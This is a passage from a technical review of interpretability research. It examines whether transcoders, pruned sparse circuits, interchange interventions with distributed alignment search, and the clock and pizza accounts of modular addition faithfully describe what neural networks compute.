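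The copies also accounted for most of the agreement with the original layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron copies alone reached the same figure, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. When the researchers retrained transcoders from a different random start, most of the latents that reappeared were neuron copies. Even in a dictionary of a million latents, only about 22,000 reappeared. That is close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer, counting each once for positive values and once for negative values.

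Jacobians measure only the response to tiny changes, and given Olah's point about superposition, a similarity of 1 shouldn't be expected. Still, if the other latents described real steps in the layer, they should improve the match by more than this. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at two cross-layer transcoders and found that the more of a latent's output went to later layers, the less the latent resembled any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that those long-range connections are unfaithful.

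Perhaps researchers should trace the neurons themselves. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they build a circuit-tracing method on them. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, but they used neurons without a trained correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski added one by keeping only the most active neurons and fitting a linear map to their combined output. This replacement stayed closer to the original model's predictions than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately.

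However, neurons are harder to read. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were active. One responded to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A transcoder had latents that were most active only on "red", with output directions close to mixtures of a few neurons. A researcher would much rather put "red" in a diagram, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model truly represents such features. The latents may capture a real concept spread over several neurons, or they may simplify a computation that has no separate step for red.

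In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe an alternative from Anthropic that gives the replacement richer parts. It uses a small number of active matrices that transform the whole input, whereas a transcoder's latents each write one fixed direction. They developed it partly because transcoders "shatter" computations into tiny pieces, such as one latent for each pair of digits in addition, where the original may use a simpler geometric rule. Their replacement matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than ordinary transcoders did, and the transcoders' match seemed to get worse as they grew. But a matrix is harder to describe in words than a direction, and the researchers could not clearly interpret all of the matrices.

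### Tests against known parts

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model for which a transcoder's latents can be compared with the correct ones, which is impossible with an ordinary model. It has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active on any token, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions. The neurons are also fairly easy to label, with an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

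Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these layers, with the right dictionary size and the right number of active latents. For each true output direction, they found the closest one in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, and the transcoder's advantage persisted when they changed the design and sparsity of both. They conclude that learning a layer's function recovers features more reliably than reconstructing its output. That comparison seems right, but a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees from the true direction, even under nearly ideal conditions and with a reconstruction error of only 1 per cent.

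Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a related test in which the known original was a real layer, one MLP in Gemma 3 4B. They trained new MLPs of the same type to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A copy with the same number of neurons contained close matches for 72.6 per cent of the original neurons. With half as many neurons, the figure fell to 28.2 per cent, and with an eighth, to 0.9 per cent. Even the smallest copy explained about 85 per cent of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 98 per cent for the largest.

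Some original neurons survived in a different form. One was active on opening brackets in asides. A copy with a quarter as many neurons had no direct match for it, but the copy's neurons for dashes, commas and digits together pushed the output in roughly the right direction. Someone who studied only the copy would find a sensible neuron for dashes and might never learn that the original had one for brackets.

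Another approach is to train models whose weights are mostly zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, then pruned the models to isolate small circuits for particular tasks. The circuits often contained recognisable concepts with simple connections between them. Drori (2026) largely reproduced these results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but found that pruning could create circuits that the full model did not use.

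In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran," the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes, but pruning had still found a small circuit for behaviour that the model had no reason to have learned.

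In other circuits, pruning changed what the parts did. One node had positive values on male names in the original model but negative values on female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that had attended to the earlier name now attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining parts carried information only from names, but the explanation no longer included how the original model found the name.

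Drori's clearest test used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". In the pruning data, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by the gender of the first name or by the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model gave the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that almost always failed on such prompts. Different random starts produced circuits that looked equally good on the pruning data but behaved in opposite ways outside it.

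A commenter on Drori's post suggested that pruning can remove many important nodes whose effects cancel. The commenter proposed removing random or deliberately harmful subsets instead, as later methods for decomposing weights do. Drori blames the pruning procedure and leaves open whether sparse weights are a good idea. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) studies single weights on the full training distribution, which avoids choosing one narrow task.

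### Connections that never matter on real data

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so researchers would like to read a model's weights directly to get a description that holds for every prompt. This is hard because some connections exist only because the model has to compress so much into so few numbers. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied these connections in a one-layer transformer. They used a transcoder for the MLP and calculated the direct effect of each readable unit on every other, such as the effect of a token on each possible next token.

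The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is real rather than a transcoder error, because it runs directly from a token to an output. It exists because the model represents 4,096 tokens in activations with only 256 entries, so their directions overlap. It slightly worsens the predictions whenever it affects them, but other parts of the model outweigh it.

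A researcher who looked for the largest weights would see a rule that the model does not use. Other weights are misleading because they cancel out. One latent is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, and a second set of inputs, through attention, almost exactly offsets them. The latent's activity depends mainly on whether the surrounding text is code and whether the current token is a line break. Negative weights, which are easy to overlook, separate line breaks from other blank space.

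Turner and colleagues scored connections by how much they changed the output and whether removing them made predictions worse. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. The remaining explanation was still very large, because writing out every connection had expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million. In a sample of connections, nearly half were helpful on average. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would give a sparser description, but they have not found one.

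They measured all of this on the training distribution. Removing the connection from "IN" to "utions" improves the description of what the model does there, but it also removes something the model would compute on other text. If an unusual prompt made "utions" a plausible continuation for other reasons, the unwanted connection could help decide the output, and the cleaned-up model would not predict that effect.

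## Whether interventions can expose a spurious algorithm

Labels and replacement models both start from activations recorded on ordinary inputs, so a plausible explanation can fit those activations and still be wrong about the network. Researchers usually respond to this objection with interventions. If a network stores a variable at a particular location, changing the value there should change the output in a way they can predict beforehand.

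### Swapping a carry

*Causal abstraction* turns this idea into a criterion: a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two give matching outputs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two-digit addition. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a carry to 1 if the result is above 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, changes the algorithm's answer from 91 to 81.

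| Sum | Ones digits | Carry | Tens digits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 29 |
| 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 0 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 81 |

Researchers then do the same to the network. They run it on 18 + 11 and record the part of an activation that they think represents the carry. They then run it on 27 + 64, overwriting that part with the recorded values. If the network answers 81, it has behaved like the algorithm. Swapping in the values from 38 + 47, which also carries a 1, should leave the answer at 91. The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps on held-out input pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

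A network that adds correctly would be unlikely to answer 81 by accident, and a network that had memorised every sum would have no carry to swap. The test therefore seems able to detect even a substitution error, which ordinary sums cannot reveal, however many are tried.

### Saying where a variable sits

Before the swap, researchers have to decide which part of the activation is the carry. They specify this with an *alignment map*, an invertible function φ that rewrites an activation h in new coordinates, some of which they assign to the carry. They then rewrite both activations, combine the carry's coordinates from one with all the other coordinates from the other, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.

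The simplest map leaves the activation as it is, so a variable has to sit in particular neurons. A rotation lets it lie along any direction. If the variable has a single direction v of length one, the swap is

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

where the base is the input whose answer should change (27 + 64) and the source is the input that supplies the new value (18 + 11). A non-linear map could also find a variable that lies along a curve.

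Researchers usually find the map with *distributed alignment search* (DAS). They choose how many coordinates to give the variable, start from a random map, and train it so that swaps produce the algorithm's answers. The network's weights stay fixed. DAS therefore optimises for the same agreement that researchers later count as evidence. Testing on new pairs guards against a map that has memorised the training pairs, but not against one that has learned a general way to make the network produce the answers of an algorithm it does not run.

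Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) observe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the question of what a network implements is closely tied to which operations on the network researchers accept as evidence.

### Pathways that are normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a very small network in which a swap succeeds for the wrong reason. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

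y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network copies its input through the third unit. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is zero on every input, though it would affect the output if it were set to a nonzero value.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third unit gives hidden units (1, 0, 5), so the output becomes 5. Swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units, instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. This second swap has the predicted effect without changing the third unit, which carries the signal. Because the first unit differs between the two inputs, swapping along v also raises the second unit from 0 to 2, which changes the output.

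Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which one of two names appears twice and the model should complete the sentence with the other. According to an earlier analysis, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing. DAS nevertheless found a direction in the MLP's neuron activations that seemed to hold the repeated name's position.

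In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) compared this direction with one that DAS found in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured the percentage by which a swap reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the lead, and a larger one puts the wrong name ahead on average, which is the aim of the swap.

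| What they swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the MLP's output weights multiply by zero, so it cannot affect anything later. Removing this part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect. Swapping all the MLP's neurons at once slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name, which would be odd if one direction among them encoded the name's position. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. DAS also found an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

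Makelov and colleagues got a similar result for facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For a pair of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", DAS could find a direction in an MLP that made the model give the other prompt's answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They also proved that each of these swaps corresponds to a simple edit of the MLP's weights. This may explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

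They expect such directions to be common. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a large part of its activation has no effect on later layers. Whenever one part of a model passes information to a later part without using an MLP between them, that MLP should contain both a direction that reflects the information and a direction that could reproduce its effect. This argument is informal, and they demonstrated the effect on only two tasks.

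### Whether these are illusions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". Several of them helped develop DAS, and one of these, Atticus Geiger, is also an author of the 2024 version of the paper they were answering.

Wu and colleagues argue that even a good explanation can fail the test of removing the disconnected part of a direction. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. The part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the third unit looks like an illusion too.

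That calculation depends on a choice of scale. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and rescaling it to length one, as the swap formula requires, gives an output of 5. But then the supposedly illusory direction also passes. Only one direction in this network affects the output, and both candidates have a component along it, so the toy example can't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that the example's distinction between faithful and dormant directions is artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates exchanges their roles. They reply that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

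The reply's more general point is stronger. Inputs make activations vary in certain directions, and there's no reason these should be exactly perpendicular to every direction that doesn't affect later layers. A faithful direction may therefore have a component that doesn't affect later layers.

Wu and colleagues also doubted the experiments. Swaps along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they took to mean that the experiment had found nothing. The figure of 46.7 per cent looks large only because it measures how much the correct name's lead over the other name shrinks. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead roughly halves but the answer stays the same. The experiments on factual recall used DAS to train each direction on a single pair of prompts, so they could confirm only the algorithm "give the other prompt's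 answer". Wu and colleagues would instead train on many examples and test on different ones.

On GPT-2 small, the two groups disagree less than the titles suggest, since neither thinks that the MLP holds the name's position. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search for it, they got about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They are right that overlap with the ignored space doesn't prove an explanation wrong. But an effect that disappears when the whole layer changes together is poor evidence of which algorithm the network runs.

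### Many explanations with perfect scores

A perfect score would resolve the complaint about 4.2 per cent, but more than one explanation could achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, or nearly so, for explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computed the XOR of its inputs, a and b.

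Several algorithms compute XOR. One could check that "a or b" is true and "a and b" is false, while another could check for "a without b" or "b without a". They always give the same result, but through different steps. When both inputs are 1, the two intermediate values are both 1 in the first algorithm and both 0 in the second.

Méloux and colleagues used the two search methods that researchers apply to larger models. They first looked for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as logic gates that were consistent with its activations. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

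These totals overstate the number of rival algorithms, because they count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. A network might also really hold a variable in two places. It is harder to dismiss cases where two different algorithms both succeed, though a network could conceivably compute the steps of both.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further. This gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same parts for many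 tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict and control a model. In their reading of the dispute about illusions, a direction found by DAS can be useful for control even if it misrepresents the mechanism. That may be good enough for an engineer whose inputs resemble the tested ones. Someone who wants to rely on the explanation on different inputs has to choose between explanations that have all passed the same test. Preferring the simplest does not always help, because simplicity didn't single one out in these experiments either.

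### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but the problem can be approached from the other end, by asking what an alignment map could achieve if nothing restricted it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map will then align any network with any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

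1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, that every input produces a distinct activation. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its activation and look up what the algorithm would do with it. Under the third assumption, some activation gives the required answer after a swap, and the map can return it. The map therefore contains the algorithm, and the network only has to supply a unique code for each input.

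Sutter and colleagues find the assumptions reasonable in practice. They prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a model's last layer may be too narrow to make every token the most likely one, but this doesn't seem to happen in real language models.

They also trained such maps for indirect object identification, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the repeated name had come first or second. With non-linear maps, untrained models of every size reached perfect interchange accuracy, even though an untrained model can't do the task and so contains no algorithm for it.

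The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a search will find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. In one experiment, they used different names for training and testing, and accuracy on the test names was low. In another task, the maps also failed for one algorithm that copied part of the input into its internal variable. Further experiments suggested that those maps had too little capacity.

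Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This pattern suggests allowing only linear maps, an intuition Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, and they may miss a variable that the model encodes non-linearly.

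As of August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The clearest non-linear example they give comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Mistral 7B represents the weekdays as a circle, which needs two dimensions, but a linear map can find the plane that contains it. Restricting the analysis to linear maps therefore looked like a practical way to avoid the theorem.

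### Linking two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter et al., 2026) shows that linear maps have a similar problem. The paper considers two directions in a model's activations. A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some property. Pushing an activation along a *steering direction* changes the output predictably. An alignment map has found a *parasite feature* if it links the two directions so that the model appears to use the property to control that output when it does not.

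One thought experiment starts with an ordinary English language model that continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", because both subjects are singular. It then adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input. Yet an alignment map can make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

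For example, suppose an activation has only two entries, the inert gender neuron and a number entry that makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. The man's sentence gives (−1, −1) and the woman's gives (1, −1). A researcher could instead use "gender" and "number minus gender" as coordinates. This is an invertible linear map, and it turns the two activations into (−1, 0) and (1, −2). Replacing the man's gender coordinate with the woman's and keeping his other coordinate gives (1, 0). In the original entries, gender is now 1 and number minus gender is 0, so number must also be 1, and the model outputs "are".

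The map, not the network, passed information from gender to the verb, because it held fixed a combination of the two. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the model contains a variable set by the subject's gender that controls the verb.

This is harder with rotations because they can't stretch anything. A swap along the direction at 45 degrees to both axes would move the man's sentence only to (0, 0), which doesn't determine the verb. If the gender neuron's values were −3 and 3 instead, the same swap would move (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model would output "are".

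Sutter and colleagues' theorem generalises the example. Suppose a model has a discriminative direction for one property and a steering direction for one kind of output, and the two aren't parallel. If the separation is good enough, some invertible linear map makes the model pass the test for an algorithm in which the property controls the output. The condition on the separation is

gap / spread > (reach + t) / 2d

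Here t is how far along the steering direction an activation must be to determine the output, gap is the distance from that threshold to the nearest activation, and reach is the furthest any activation lies along the direction. The two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of the midpoint of the discriminative direction, each at least d from it, and spread is the largest difference within a group. For example, if reach is 2 and t and d are both 1, the spread must be less than two thirds of the gap. Swaps between the groups can then be large enough to change the output, while swaps within a group are too small to do so.

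The theorem doesn't require the model to connect the property with the output. A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions, mainly that the groups are far apart compared with the range of activations along the steering direction. Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case. Checking for disconnected parts can miss a parasite feature, because such a feature needs neither a part that later layers don't use nor a silent pathway. The discriminative direction may be a real feature that the model uses for something else, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs.

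### Parasite features in Pythia and Llama

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had thought subspace swaps were safer than in an MLP. Sutter and colleagues used maps that were only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the whole activation, applied a further linear transformation to two coordinates, and swapped one of the two.

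A test in Pythia-1B used the nonsense rule that a feminine subject takes a plural verb. The model handles English agreement well, so it shouldn't contain such a rule. The maps nevertheless gave strong control over the verb on sentences held back for testing. The result was the same in Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT2-Medium, plain rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps, which may mean that rotations found parasites there too.

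The carry is the more worrying case because a researcher might well expect to find one. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, and an earlier benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed the carry as a variable the model may use. Rotations failed to find the carry, but the slightly more flexible map found it, and its swaps at layer 20 changed the tens digit as the carry algorithm predicts.

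By the usual standard, that would have been a successful explanation. Sutter and colleagues then moved activations to points all over the plane formed by the map's two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry and sums without one formed separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions where the answer went up or down by 10 lay in opposite directions along the other diagonal.

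As a control, they applied the same kind of map in Pythia-1B to a feature that the model should have, number agreement between subject and verb. Here each group of sentences lay inside the region that produced its own verb form, and moving a sentence with a singular subject to where the plural ones lie made the model use a plural verb. One would expect this difference between the two maps if the plane for agreement holds a working variable and the earlier plane holds two unrelated directions.

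They also removed the supposed carry plane from Llama's activations, and its accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When they removed random planes instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13. The supposed carry plane may therefore matter slightly more than a random one. But 45 per cent of all pairs of two-digit numbers involve a carry from the ones column, so a model that relied on this plane for the carry should get roughly half its sums wrong without it.

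Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the plane was unused. The model may also have already used the carry by layer 20, leaving only a record that later layers don't use. Removing that record would then not reduce accuracy, even though the model did add with a carry.

Their most convincing evidence, which doesn't depend on removal, comes from training the same kind of map at the same layer to make the carry change the answer by n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. With n = 3, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should give 88. Accuracy was at least 96.6 per cent for every n. A model that adds correctly doesn't use a carry worth 3, so these swaps must have linked two directions that the model does not link in this way. If the method succeeds for every wrong value, its success with 10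 is very little evidence that the model uses a carry worth 10.

Another example used reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. The map made Llama's answer depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, rather than on the adjectives that should have determined it. Swapping the topic raised the probability of the intended answer relative to the other about 37-fold. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data, so testing on new words doesn't always expose a parasite feature.

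Sutter and colleagues call a feature a parasite only if its two directions are causally independent, but they do not define independence exactly. Instead, they give two conditions, either of which they think should normally be enough: the directions concern unrelated things, like gender and verb number, or moving along one leaves the effect of the other unchanged. The judgement is uncontroversial for the sentence about the woman, but for a carry in addition it depends on evidence like the plane and the wrong values of n.

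### What a successful swap is evidence for

A successful swap shows that the inputs differ along the coordinate the researchers changed, and that the changed activation produces the output they predicted. This is enough for steering, but it doesn't show that the network carries information from that coordinate to the output when it runs without intervention, which an explanation of the network's algorithm must establish.

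The easiest further check is to run the same search for an algorithm that must be wrong, such as one with a carry worth 3. Repeating the search on networks with random weights serves a similar purpose, as it does for labels and probes. If the search succeeds in either case, the original score does not show that the network uses the proposed algorithm. A failure is more informative if the wrong algorithm is about as complicated as the proposed one, since otherwise the search might fail only because the wrong algorithm was harder to fit.

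Removal tests whether the model needs the variable. A large drop in performance is more informative than a small one, provided that removing the same number of random directions does less damage. A small drop is ambiguous for the same reasons as with Llama's carry. Removing the variable at several layers would help check whether the model had already used it before the removal.

A simpler map is less able to perform the computation being credited to the network. A variable that sits in a few neurons, or that a rotation can find, is therefore better supported than one that only a deep non-linear map can find. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and researchers who trained probes had already argued over the same trade-off without settling it. If the model's real variable is complicated, researchers who allow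 only simple maps will wrongly conclude that it isn't there.

When the map leaves few enough coordinates to plot, researchers can check whether ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that are supposed to produce their outputs. If all of them lie in a neutral area, and the outputs change only in regions that no input reaches, the swap probably works through something other than the model's normal route. This is much harder to see in high-dimensional maps.

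None of these checks traces the variable through the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues did this for the direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream. The heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the name's position wrote to that direction. Activations along it differed strongly depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the prompt, and its effect survived when they removed the part that the later heads can't read. Together, these results are much better evidence than the swap alone. The tracing was possible because other researchers had already worked out by hand which heads were involved.

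Nobody has done this for Llama's carry. Sutter and colleagues point out that finding a parasite feature does not rule out the real one, which the model might represent non-linearly. Llama may use a carry that their map missed, or it may add without a carry.

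## Rival algorithms found for addition and group multiplication

Small networks trained on one mathematical task are much easier to study than Llama. Researchers know the task exactly, can train hundreds of copies, and can run every possible input, so a shortage of test inputs can't explain why a published algorithm turns out to be wrong. Several groups have checked each other's work on two of these tasks, modular addition and the multiplication of permutations. For each task, other researchers challenged the first convincing account within a year.

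### Adding angles

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all pairs. The model first memorised those pairs and only much later began to get the others right. The researchers worked out an algorithm from its weights and activations.

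The network places each number on a circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, where numbers lie along a line. Modulo 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Their angles add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

The network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it has to use the formulas for adding angles:

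cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. For 7 + 8, the answer 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the gap would be only about 0.0015. The network modulo 113 therefore used five circles with different step sizes and added up the scores. For 7 + 8, adding a second circle with 150-degree steps gives 3 a total of 2, and no other number gets more than 1.

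Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. The five circles span ten directions in the MLP's activations. Keeping only those ten directions halved the network's loss, while removing them made it do worse than random guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines did not change the network's accuracy. Later papers call this algorithm the clock.

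### Averaging two points

The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which a transformer can do with attention. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them at a constant value. The networks with fixed attention still arranged the numbers in circles and learned to add, but did so by averaging the two numbers' points.

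Modulo 12, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both equal 3. The midpoint between 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, 0.97 of the way from the centre to the circle, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies on the opposite side, at 45 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the line through these two points, and doubling either angle gives the position of 3. The network can double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, so the researchers named this algorithm the pizza.

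It has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The points for 1 and 7 are at 30 and 210 degrees, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the correct answers are 8 and 10. At that frequency, the pizza has no signal at all for these sums. The clock adds 30 and 210 to get 240 degrees, the position of 8, and its signal is as strong as for any other sum. The formulas for the scores differ by one factor:

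clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, and numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. For two numbers 29 apart, the extra factor is 0.03 on a circle with steps of 1/59 of a turn, but 0.999 on a circle with steps twice as large. A network with several circles can therefore get all 3,481 sums right with either method, so crediting it with the wrong one would be a pure substitution error.

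The two algorithms give the same answers, but they can be told apart by the scores the networks assign to those answers. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the network with constant attention, but not in one with ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at particular distances. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, while the ordinary network was still perfect. They also compared how the scores responded to small changes in each input. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so a network that averages should respond similarly to both. The similarity was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network but only 33 per cent in the ordinary one.

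The clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variance in the scores on each of the constant-attention network's three main circles, while the pizza formula explained 99 per cent. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula could have taken the 75 per cent as support for it and treated the rest as noise.

Many networks fit neither account. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles that met the study's strict criterion. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others placed the numbers along lines or complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work.

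### Shared structure beneath the clock and the pizza

In 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which solves a problem about a large modulus by solving smaller ones. For example, the remainders a sum leaves after division by 3 and by 4 determine its value modulo 12. For 7 + 8 = 15, those remainders are 0 and 3, so the answer is 3, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves both.

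A prime such as 59 can't be broken up this way. But a neuron can still be active on a group of numbers that includes the right answer, and neurons with other frequencies are active on other groups. Their combined scores then favour the one number that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to score clearly higher than the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves in transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers, many of the networks remained perfectly accurate across a wide range of training settings.

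This work also corrects a detail of the clock account. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons with products of waves in the two inputs. In the first layer, a plain sum fits best:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that differ between neurons.

The shared algorithm is convincing at its own level, but it predicts less than the two it unites because it is more abstract. For example, it doesn't predict whether a circle should give a weaker signal for 1 + 7 than for 7 + 8. McCracken and colleagues also cannot explain why one kind of single-layer network learns every available frequency when most others learn only a few. They ask whether such networks learn something that everyone has missed.

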